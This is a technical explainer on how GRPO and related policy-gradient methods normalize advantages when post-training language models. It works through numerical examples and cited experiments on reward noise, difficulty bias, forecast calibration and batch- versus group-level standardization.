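*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu et al., 2026) gives an example with two groups of three responses, one scored 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group could contain a failure, a half-success and a complete success, while the responses in the second are nearly equal in quality. The standard deviations are 0.408 and 0.0408, and GRPO, which divides by them, gives both groups the same advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. RLOO preserves the tenfold difference in spread, giving the first group −0.75, 0 and 0.75 and the second −0.075, 0 and 0.075.

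In a group of two responses, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the order of the scores. If the scores differ by d, each lies d/2 from their mean, and the standard deviation is also d/2, so the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1 (±0.71 with the sample standard deviation). Scores of 2.00 and 2.01 therefore produce the same values as scores of −5 and 5. The division multiplies the distance from the mean by 200 in the first case and divides it by 5 in the second.

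| Scores | Standard deviation σ | Factor 1/σ | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.408 | 2.45 | −0.75, 0, 0.75 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.0408 | 24.5 | −0.075, 0, 0.075 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 2.00, 2.01 | 0.005 | 200 | −0.01, 0.01 | −1, 1 |
| −5, 5 | 5 | 0.2 | −10, 10 | −1, 1 |

Discarding the size of the reward difference does not always change the result of training. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys, with a reward computed from the survey data. With two responses per question, the squared error was 0.508 with the division and 0.491 without it, which they regard as indistinguishable. In this case, both versions favor whichever answer is more popular with humans, so both end up giving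 the majority answer almost every time, and the size of each update hardly matters. With four responses, the errors were 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it.

### What grows without limit

As the scores in a group get closer together, 1/σ, the factor by which GRPO multiplies a difference in score, grows without limit, but the ceiling of √(G−1) on any advantage still holds. If the narrow group above had scores of 0.4995, 0.5 and 0.5005, the factor would be about 2,450 and the advantages would still be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Some descriptions of this effect incorrectly say that the advantages grow without limit. For example, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies language-model agents trained with small extra rewards for predicting what they will observe next, puts its analysis under the heading "Bounded returns, unbounded advantages".

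The limit on an advantage can be fairly high. In that agent training, the program standardized each step's reward against the rewards for all the steps in about four attempts at a task, a pool of up to 200 numbers. The limit is 14.1 for 200 numbers, compared with 1.7 for four. A tiny reward at one step can therefore receive a large advantage if the other 199 rewards are nearly identical.

Under the simplification used earlier, a group of nearly equal scores contributes a gradient no larger than any other group's, whereas an exploding advantage would produce an unusually large one. A plot of gradient norms during training therefore looks normal, and gradient-norm clipping does not specifically limit that group's effect.

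Nor does the small constant in GRPO's denominator help much. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the formula is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + 10⁻⁶)

Adding 10⁻⁶ to the standard deviation σ multiplies every advantage by σ/(σ + 10⁻⁶), unless all scores are equal. This halves the advantages when σ is one millionth, but reduces them by only 0.002% in the narrow group, where σ = 0.0408. The constant also limits the magnification to a factor of one million.

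Rounding alone can produce differences far above that threshold. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for neural networks, neighboring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. Suppose a reward model using this format gives seven responses a score of 1.5 and the eighth the next value up. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, about the same as the response in the previous section whose score was wrong by 10 points.

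A constant of 0.1 would cut the narrow group's advantages to ±0.36 and leave the wide group's at ±0.98. It would also make the result depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, which the division otherwise cancels.

### When small differences are mostly noise

Magnifying small reward differences does harm mainly when they are within the reward model's margin of error. If the reward model could reliably distinguish a response that deserves 0.55 from one that deserves 0.50, dividing by the standard deviation would only make the policy learn the distinction faster.

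Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, express this with a simple noise model. They developed DARLING, a training method that rewards responses for being both good and different from one another. They write each score as

rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

where fᵢ is the response's true quality and εᵢ is an error with variance τ². If errors are unrelated to quality, the variance of the scores in a group is approximately Var(f) + τ². GRPO divides by the square root of this sum, so the squared advantages in every group average 1, and a fraction τ²/(Var(f) + τ²) of that comes from the errors.

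If the responses to a prompt are almost equally good, with Var(f) = 0.01, and the noise variance is 0.04, the total variance is 0.05 and noise accounts for 80% of the squared advantage. On a second prompt with the same noise but Var(f) = 1, noise accounts for about 4%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages average 1 on both prompts, so the nearly uninformative prompt counts as much in the update as the informative one.

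Without the division, the average squared deviation from the group mean is 0.05 on the first prompt and 1.04 on the second. The first prompt's advantages are much smaller but still 80% noise, because subtracting a mean cannot separate quality from error. In a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, noise makes up 42% of the total squared advantage with the division and 7% without it.

With the same numbers, if quality and error both follow normal distributions, the better response in a group of two gets the higher score 65% of the time on the first prompt and 94% of the time on the second. GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, so it gives a ranking that is wrong 35% of the time the same weight as one that is wrong 6% of the time.

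*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, derives a related lower bound on the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt. For a fixed amount of reward noise, the bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the prompt's reward variance, and inversely proportional to the number of responses sampled. In the noise model above, this ratio of variances cannot exceed 1, because the errors are part of the reward variance. It reaches 1 when the responses are equally good and the advantages consist entirely of noise.

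How harmful this is depends partly on how the reward model's errors vary across prompts. The calculation assumes that they are equally large on every prompt. If they were instead proportional to the true differences in quality, noise would account for the same share of the reward variation on every prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation would not favor prompts with less reliable scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify errors that more sampling would not cancel. A learned reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same text, and many responses may share that error. Suppose a reward model scores answers with bulleted lists 0.05 too high. This hardly affects the advantages when the responses to a prompt differ greatly in quality. But if the responses are otherwise equal, GRPO scales the 0.05 difference up to full-sized advantages, which train the model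 towards bulleted lists on every such prompt.

### Experiments with graded rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that omits the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt and scoring them with Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges responses against those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate was 31.9% before training, 48.74% after ordinary GRPO and 52.57% after GRPO without the division. On the creative-writing prompts of a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%.

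They repeated the comparison for two rewards that combine the reward model's score with a measure of how much a response differs from the rest of its group. One measure counts word sequences that appear in no other response, and the other uses a trained classifier to predict whether two responses mean the same thing.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Creative writing, with division | Creative writing, without |
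|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 48.74 | 52.57 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Combined with word-sequence diversity | 48.48 | 53.82 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Combined with diversity of meaning | 51.64 | 55.15 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

AlpacaEval scores improved by 3.5 to 5.3 points in all three comparisons, and creative writing improved in two. This agreement makes the gains less likely to be due to chance, but each figure comes from a single trained model, and the error ranges for 61.1% and 68.1% overlap slightly.

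The result is consistent with the noise model but doesn't prove it, because dropping the division has other effects. It gives less weight to prompts with closely spaced scores, but it also gives more weight to prompts with widely spaced ones and changes the size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty, whose coefficient was the same in these runs. Showing that magnified noise was the cause would require measuring the reward model's errors on different prompts and checking whether the harm came from prompts where those errors were large relative to the true differences.

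Weng and colleagues dealt with the change in overall size by using a fixed multiplier. Their version of the advantage is

Aᵢ = 6 (rᵢ − r̄)

Multiplying by 6 instead of dividing by σ keeps typical advantages about as large as standardized ones. The two scalings match when σ is 0.167. Groups with a smaller spread get smaller advantages than under GRPO, and groups with a larger spread get larger ones. The paper's two examples would receive advantages of ±3 and ±0.3, whereas GRPO gives ±1.22 for both.

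In this study, a general-purpose language model, rather than a trained reward model, graded each response against a list of criteria written for the prompt and gave it an overall mark. Short programs checked explicit requirements such as length. The final score was a weighted average between 0 and 1. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the versions with and without the division behaved alike early in training. After that, the version without it improved faster on both the training reward and an instruction-following benchmark, and reached a higher peak. Weng and colleagues call this a diagnostic and present it only as smoothed curves. It used a different grading model from their main experiments, which all omitted the division, so they provide no further comparison.

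They also measured how noisy such grades are by scoring the same responses ten times, using 16 responses to each of 100 prompts. A response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time when only the language model's grades counted, and 11.8% of the time when the programmed checks counted as well. A change of sign reverses whether training encourages or discourages the response. In groups whose scores are close, dividing by the standard deviation scales these reversed advantages up to full size, though it does not affect their sign.

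### Prompts that are nearly all right or all wrong

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases training even when every reward is correct, an objection that led to Dr. GRPO. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the policy solves a prompt with probability p. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Dividing by it therefore gives the most weight to prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails. The paper calls this a question-level difficulty bias. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation would not cause it, because all prompts would share one divisor.

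The bias amounts to a different training objective. Without the division, the average update for a prompt follows ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. With it, and with a large group, the update follows

∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p )

GRPO therefore increases the arcsine expression rather than the success rate itself, so going from 1% to 2% correct counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Dr. GRPO weights the two gains equally. The better choice depends on the developers' goals, and those who care about hard problems may welcome the extra weight on the first gain.

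Descriptions of this bias tend to exaggerate it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that a group split 7–1 has a "tiny standard deviation", and that GRPO gives almost-decided prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0.5 for an even one, so the division multiplies their advantages by 3.02 and 2 respectively. But the 7–1 group's advantages are smaller on average before the division. Afterwards, the mean squared advantage is 1 in both groups, and the mean absolute advantage is 0.66 in the 7–1 group and 1 in the even one.

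*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives an identity in which the multiplier on GRPO's update for a prompt is σ, the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ, so its multiplier is σ². An even split gets 0.5 under GRPO and 0.25 under Dr. GRPO, while a 7–1 split gets 0.33 and 0.11. Both methods give the even split the larger multiplier, but the ratio between the two splits is larger under Dr. GRPO.

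Right-or-wrong rewards also limit the magnification, because the standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong answers cannot be arbitrarily small. With fractional rewards, it can be much smaller. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers language models that recommend items, where the reward is the share of respondents who named the recommended item. Suppose 40 people responded, and only one of eight recommendation lists contains an item that anyone named. If one person named it, that list gets a reward of 0.025, the other seven get zero, and the successful list's advantage is 2.65. Its advantage would be the same if all 40 people had named the item.

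One 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward and with division by the group's standard deviation broke down after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. A 2-billion-parameter model trained successfully with an added control on response length, and the division improved its results. The paper therefore describes the 40-fold magnification as a worst case. The reward did not come from a learned model, so even an exact reward can have this problem if it distinguishes many levels.

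Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards have found that the division makes little difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated their ablation on mathematics, using a program to check the answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 problems and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The average share of correct answers was 23.40% with the division and 23.50% without it. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 53.42% with it and 53.37% without. They attribute the result to the absence of noise, since every difference between a 0 and a 1 is real. The difficulty bias was still present in these runs, so its effect on the final scores must have been small or have cancelled out. The result also qualifies their general statement that normalization helps when rewards are reliable.

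*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics. Dr. GRPO, which also changes how the loss treats response length, reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. Two runs of the same method could differ by up to 1.8 points. At this small scale and with so few steps, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

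Removing the division can also hurt training when a rule-based reward has several parts. In a tool-calling experiment in *GDPO* (2026), models trained without the division never learned the required output format, while models trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time.

### Overconfident forecasts

The clearest damage has appeared in forecasting, where dividing by the standard deviation changes the answer training favors. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability that an event will happen. The reward, computed without a learned reward model, was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

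A group of two shows how the division spoils this. Let the true probability be 80%, and let one response say 80% and the other 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores higher by 0.118. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores lower by 0.693. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the average difference is

0.8 × 0.118 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.044

so RLOO moves the policy towards the accurate forecast of 80%. GRPO reduces both differences to their signs. The 90% forecast gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not, an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. The small gain from being slightly too confident is magnified, the large penalty is muted, and the policy moves towards 90%. The same reasoning then favors 95% over 90%, and so on up to the highest forecast allowed.

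Larger groups retain some information about the size of the differences, but the same imbalance remains. Once most forecasts for a prompt are high, their rewards are close together if the event happens and far apart if it does not. GRPO therefore divides by a small number when the event happens and a large one when it does not. Unlike errors that are independent across responses, this distortion does not average out over more samples. It depends on the whole group being scored against the same random outcome, so it does not carry over directly to a reward model that gives each text a fixed score.

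Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities. GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half and to the highest when it was above. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on results from real experiments, with four responses per question, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

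| Method | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |

Accuracy barely changed because here it counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%. PPO, which does not divide by a group's standard deviation either, was also well calibrated. In the gene experiments, the GRPO figures come from late in training, long after its score on validation questions had begun to fall. Stopping sooner might have given a less overconfident model.

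*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. If q(k) is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when k occurs, then in a large group GRPO's update moves the model toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/σₖ, ignoring the small constant. For example, if three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the target becomes 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03. Other standard deviations could make the target flatter than the true distribution, so the division need not cause overconfidence. It leaves the target unchanged only when all the σₖ are equal.

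One test of the division used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, which searched news articles and forecast real events from a prediction market. Each group had 16 responses. One pair of runs based the reward on the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the stated probabilities, so lower is better. The other pair based it on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731. After training on the Brier reward, the score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. After training on the logarithmic reward, it was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. With both rewards, training made the forecasts worse when it used the division and better when it didn't.

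Part of the gap in the first pair came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. With the division, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were unusable, compared with 3 without it. In the second pair the counts were 10 and 13, yet the gap was just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts, the difference in how often the model picked the correct outcome was not statistically significant in either pair. The runs with the division had become too sure of their first choice.

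## When does dividing by a standard deviation help, and over which scores should it be taken?

The main argument for dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it adjusts the step size to each prompt's curvature, which is how fast the slope of the expected reward changes as the policy's parameters change. A gradient step relies on the slope at the current parameters holding for the whole step, so a long step overshoots where curvature is high. A standard rule in optimization therefore sets the step size to one divided by the largest curvature. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that prompts with a small reward variance also have low curvature. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step on these prompts, where a longer step is tolerable and a short one would waste time.

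### The standard deviation as a step size

For right-or-wrong rewards, with p again the probability that the policy solves a prompt, the variance is p(1−p), and Ge and colleagues' bound is

curvature of p ≤ 4X² p(1−p)

where X is a constant that depends on the numerical features the policy uses. The bound is X² for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.04X² for one that it solves 99% of the time. A success rate close to 0 or 1 has flattened out, so its slope changes little.

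GRPO divides by the standard deviation, although this bound seems to call for dividing by the variance. The bound applies only at the current parameters, and a step moves away from them. Within a distance of √(p(1−p))/X from the current parameters, the curvature can be as high as 2.5X²√(p(1−p)), which is proportional to the standard deviation. With the learning rate in Ge and colleagues' theorem, a standardized step covers at most 80% of that distance, so this larger bound holds for the whole step.

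Their convergence theorems give an upper bound on how large the gradient can still be after a given number of steps. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies this bound by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards, taken over prompts and steps. The bound therefore shrinks if that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. In their smaller training runs, the multiplier stayed below 1 throughout and ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones. However, a smaller bound does not prove faster training, and the versions with and without the division performed alike early in these runs, when the multiplier was already below 1.

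The proof needs strong assumptions. Each question has exactly one response that earns the reward. The policy is log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for the prompt. Updates use plain gradient ascent, with exact gradients and exactly known variances. Different prompts also have orthogonal features, so an update on one prompt doesn't affect the others. In practice, GRPO estimates both the gradient and the variance from perhaps eight responses and passes the result to Adam. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became increasingly coupled later.

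Orthogonality also removes the conflict with the difficulty bias described in the previous section. If prompts do not interact, giving one more weight changes how fast the policy learns it but not what the policy can eventually achieve on the others. The weighting can also affect the final policy when prompts do interact.

The theorem covers only right-or-wrong rewards, but part of the argument extends to graded scores. For a log-linear policy, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected score J is

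E[ (r − J)(x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ ]

where x is the response's feature vector and x̄ is its mean. Its size is at most σ, the standard deviation of the scores, times the largest squared distance between x and x̄. A prompt with closely spaced scores therefore has low curvature here too, and a longer step on it is safe in the sense that it will not overshoot. But the longer step speeds up progress on the reward model's scores, including their errors. With exact gradients, the theory also leaves out sampling noise, so it does not answer the objection that the scores in a narrow group may differ mostly by error.

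To check this on real models, Ge and colleagues measured the squared gradients of the log-probabilities, a proxy for curvature that takes little compute. These had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance when both came from the same checkpoint, and almost none when they came from different checkpoints. The same-checkpoint correlation is moderate, and the proxy is related but not identical to the curvature in the theorem.

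They then compared three options with the same group-mean baseline: dividing by the group's own standard deviation, dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole mini-batch, and not dividing. Each group had eight responses. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Policy and problems | Group's standard deviation | Batch's standard deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
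| 1.5 billion parameters, easier grade-school problems | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, harder grade-school problems | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 84.2 ± 1.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, a harder benchmark | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, mostly solved problems | 85.9 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.6 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

With the smaller model, all three versions had similar accuracy for the first 100 steps. Many groups were all right or all wrong and provided no learning signal, and the remaining prompts had similar success rates, so every divisor weighted them alike. From step 100 to step 300, success rates spread out, and dividing by the group's standard deviation came to outperform not dividing by about 3 points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones. The gap then stopped growing and settled at about 2 points on the easier problems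 and 3 on the harder ones. Ge and colleagues link this change to the growing interaction between prompts, though accuracy on the easier problems was also close to its ceiling. All three versions used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the tuning did not favor dividing by the group's standard deviation.

The 7-billion-parameter model in the last row could solve 68% of its training problems at the start. Few prompts still produced mixed groups, those few were similar in difficulty, and dividing by the group's standard deviation no longer helped. On a harder training set, the same model scored about 6 points higher with this division than without it, but that result comes from a single run evaluated on a small set of competition problems.

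Ge and colleagues also tested a variant, IS-GRPO, that draws prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their scores and then divides by it. On average the two operations cancel, so the update points in the direction that raises the plain success rate, without the difficulty bias, while each step keeps its adapted size. On the mostly solved problems IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, about a point above the others. Ge and colleagues attribute the gain to the sampling rule, which soon stops drawing prompts that the policy always solves.

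### Why right-or-wrong rewards are forgiving

In a group of G responses, k of them correct, the standard deviation σ of the scores is √(k(G−k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* centers on this quantity. The factor 1/σ is smallest when half the responses are correct, where it equals 2, and largest when one response differs from all the others, where it equals G/√(G−1).

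| Group size | Factor for an even split | Largest factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.02 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 4.13 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 2 | 8.06 | 4.03 |

With eight responses and binary scores, dividing by the standard deviation can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. Adam largely cancels any scaling that all prompts share, so the division mainly affects training through this change in relative weight. With continuous scores, the change has no such limit.

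Small groups also weaken the difficulty bias. In the limit of very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate, relative to one with a 50% success rate, by 2.3. The paper's exact formula for finite groups implies a factor of only 1.33 when G is 8. About two thirds of the groups for the harder prompt contain no correct answer and drop out of the update. In a group with one correct answer, the division multiplies the advantages by 3.02, whereas using the true success rate would multiply them by 4.59.

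The same paper estimates the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation would raise the share of the gradient that goes to extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. The paper also estimates that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. Those groups have zero advantages whatever the divisor, so on such data the choice of problems may matter more than the divisor.

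Verifiable rewards are less forgiving when they have more than two levels. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1 and a correct expression another 0.9, with four responses per puzzle. Consider two possible groups:

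| Rewards | σ | Advantages with division | Advantages without division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.390 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.675, −0.225, −0.225, −0.225 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.043 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, −0.075 |

In the first group one response solves the puzzle, and in the second all four fail and one is also badly formatted. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the formatting error as much influence as the solution, whereas without the division the solution counts nine times as much, as the reward designer intended. Park and colleagues left out the division in their main runs, but some runs of their small models still never learned to earn more than the formatting reward. They started training the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models with larger groups, which are more likely to contain a correct answer.

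### How much bias does the group's standard deviation cause?

Hu and colleagues object instead that a response's own score is included in the standard deviation used to normalize it. An unusually high score therefore raises both the numerator and the denominator of its advantage. They hoped to avoid this bias by standardizing over the batch.

Their proof assumes that the scores for a prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ². If response i deviates from the true mean by εᵢ, the expected variance of its group is

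((G−1)²/G²) σ² + ((G−1)/G²) εᵢ²

The second term grows with εᵢ, so on average GRPO divides extreme scores by a larger number. Hu and colleagues conclude that the average advantage for a given εᵢ cannot equal εᵢ. (One step in the proof sets a term to zero that is not zero, because the group's standard deviation is smaller when the other scores happen to lie closer to response i's. The conclusion holds anyway.)

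By that criterion, almost any scaling counts as biased. Even dividing by 2 would fail the test, though it would only halve the learning rate. The more important test is whether the average advantage stays proportional to a score's deviation from the true mean. Under the same normal model, responses in a group of eight that score one, two and three true standard deviations above the true mean receive average advantages of 1.01, 1.66 and 2.02. In a batch of 1,024, they receive 1.00, 2.00 and 2.99. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore hardly distorts ordinary scores, but it reduces the average advantage of a three-sigma score by a third, which is a milder form of the √(G−1) ceiling.

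With right-or-wrong rewards, the dependence does not misdirect the average update for a prompt at all. Once the number of correct answers in a group is fixed, those answers are still a random sample of the policy's correct answers, and the same is true of the wrong ones. Averaging the identity from the previous section over all possible groups then gives

average update = ( E[σ] / (p(1−p)) ) ∇p

where E[σ] is the average standard deviation of the group's rewards. The direction is that of ∇p, as it would be without the division. Only the weight in front depends on the prompt, and for eight responses it is 1.86 at p = 0.5 and 2.47 at p = 0.05. Their ratio is the 1.33 found above. For these rewards, then, the bias Hu and colleagues prove is the difficulty bias under another description.

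One of their experiments appears to show far greater harm. They trained on only 30 questions from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and tested on the 2025 competition.

| Method | Accuracy on training questions | New questions, one attempt | New questions, solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |

GRPO clearly memorized the training questions, but the divisor is not the only difference between the two methods. This version of REINFORCE++ also subtracts the batch mean, whereas GRPO subtracts the group mean. The two models had also fitted the training questions to different degrees. Testing each model when it reached 71% on the training questions would show whether GRPO generalizes worse or simply memorizes sooner. REINFORCE++ did not generalize well either. It succeeded on 2.5% of attempts and solved 40%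 of the questions within 16 attempts, the highest share possible at that rate, so it solved about 12 questions roughly once each in 16 tries.

Hu and colleagues found smaller differences in ordinary training. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7, with the advantage coming from puzzles with four or more people. After training on a standard mathematics dataset, REINFORCE++ scored 2.1 and 1.3 points higher than GRPO on two competition benchmarks and 1 point lower on problems like those in training.

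The group-baseline version of REINFORCE++ is a closer test of the divisor's effect because it subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does. Hu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The model averaged 24.10% over five competition benchmarks, compared with 22.58% when trained with GRPO. However, a single benchmark accounted for about 1.1 points of the 1.5-point difference, and the two methods also estimated the KL penalty differently.

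### Group or batch?

"The batch's standard deviation" can mean two different numbers, even when the baseline is the group mean. Ge and colleagues used the standard deviation of the raw scores in their comparison. The group-baseline version of REINFORCE++ uses the standard deviation of the scores after subtracting each group's mean. The first number is never smaller than the second, because the variance of the raw scores equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means.

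With a learned reward model, the standard deviation of the raw scores can be much larger than the standard deviation within groups. In the scores that Li, Tian and colleagues saved, most of the variation was between prompts, so dividing by the raw standard deviation would make typical advantages about a seventh as large as dividing by the within-group one. Adam would cancel most of that difference, but a KL penalty in the loss would become about seven times as strong relative to the reward. The raw standard deviation also includes variation from the reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt.

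*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic comparison of group and batch statistics. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt, and tested them on six benchmarks. With the group mean as the baseline, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. That explanation fits a standard deviation taken over the raw scores, but one taken after subtracting each group's mean can make gradients larger, because every group with eight identical scores adds eight zeros and shrinks the divisor.

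A separate experiment compared training with and without division by the batch's standard deviation, subtracting the batch mean in both cases. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, and training was more stable and the model more accurate without the division. On hard problems, the rewards continued to vary and the division made little difference.

Liu and colleagues describe the failure on easy data as similar to the difficulty bias. A batch-wide divisor does not cause that bias, but it can magnify the advantages of the few wrong responses in a mostly correct batch. If 99% of the responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.0995, so each correct response gets an advantage of 0.1 and each wrong one gets −9.95. Advantages in a standardized group of eight cannot go beyond ±2.65. So even with right-or-wrong rewards, batch standardization can produce more extreme advantages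 than group standardization.

Liu and colleagues present their results as smoothed curves, and one finding suggests caution about small differences between them. They report that batch-level normalization gives steadier improvement when rewards have a larger scale. With only two possible rewards, however, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the two values are. Their configuration also had no KL penalty through which the scale could matter. The difference must therefore come from chance or from some part of the training other than the advantages.

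In *GPG*, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a slight advantage for dividing by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with right-or-wrong rewards and a plain policy-gradient loss, without ratio clipping or a KL penalty. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks was 45.3 when they divided by the group's standard deviation, 44.9 with the batch's and 43.9 without division. The 2024 AIME, one of the five, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there would raise the average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between group and batch. The group's 1.4-point lead over no division depends on another small benchmark, where the model scored 60.0 with group division and 52.5 without division.

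That lead reversed when Chu and colleagues corrected for unanimous groups. These groups contribute zero gradient but still count in the batch average, so the update shrinks as they become more common. When the average excluded them, the score was 47.8 without division and 44.1 with division by the group's standard deviation. They think division had helped earlier because it partly made up for the shrinking update.

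This can be only a small part of the explanation. With eight responses per group, dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies a mixed group's centred scores by 2 to 3.02, regardless of how many other groups are unanimous. The standard deviation of the centred scores across the batch would compensate better, since it falls as the number of unanimous groups rises. If three quarters of the groups are unanimous, the update needs to be four times as large, but dividing by this batch standard deviation only doubles it.

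Other large training projects have found little or no difference. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, compared group normalization, minibatch normalization and no normalization, and found no significant effect on benchmark performance or the growth in response length. Mistral adopted minibatch normalization. Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues with experiments on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours, which found batch normalization "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance".

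Prompt selection helps explain why the divisor mattered so little for Mistral. Its researchers sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and discarded problems that the model never solved or solved too easily. Together with other checks, this cut the set from 501,000 problems to 38,000. During training they also removed groups in which every response had the same reward. The filtering left fewer of the lopsided groups that the division weights most heavily. Because the rewards included small amounts for format, language and length, a group of otherwise equal answers could still have a very small standard deviation. Any magnification of those differences was too weak or too rare to show up in the results.

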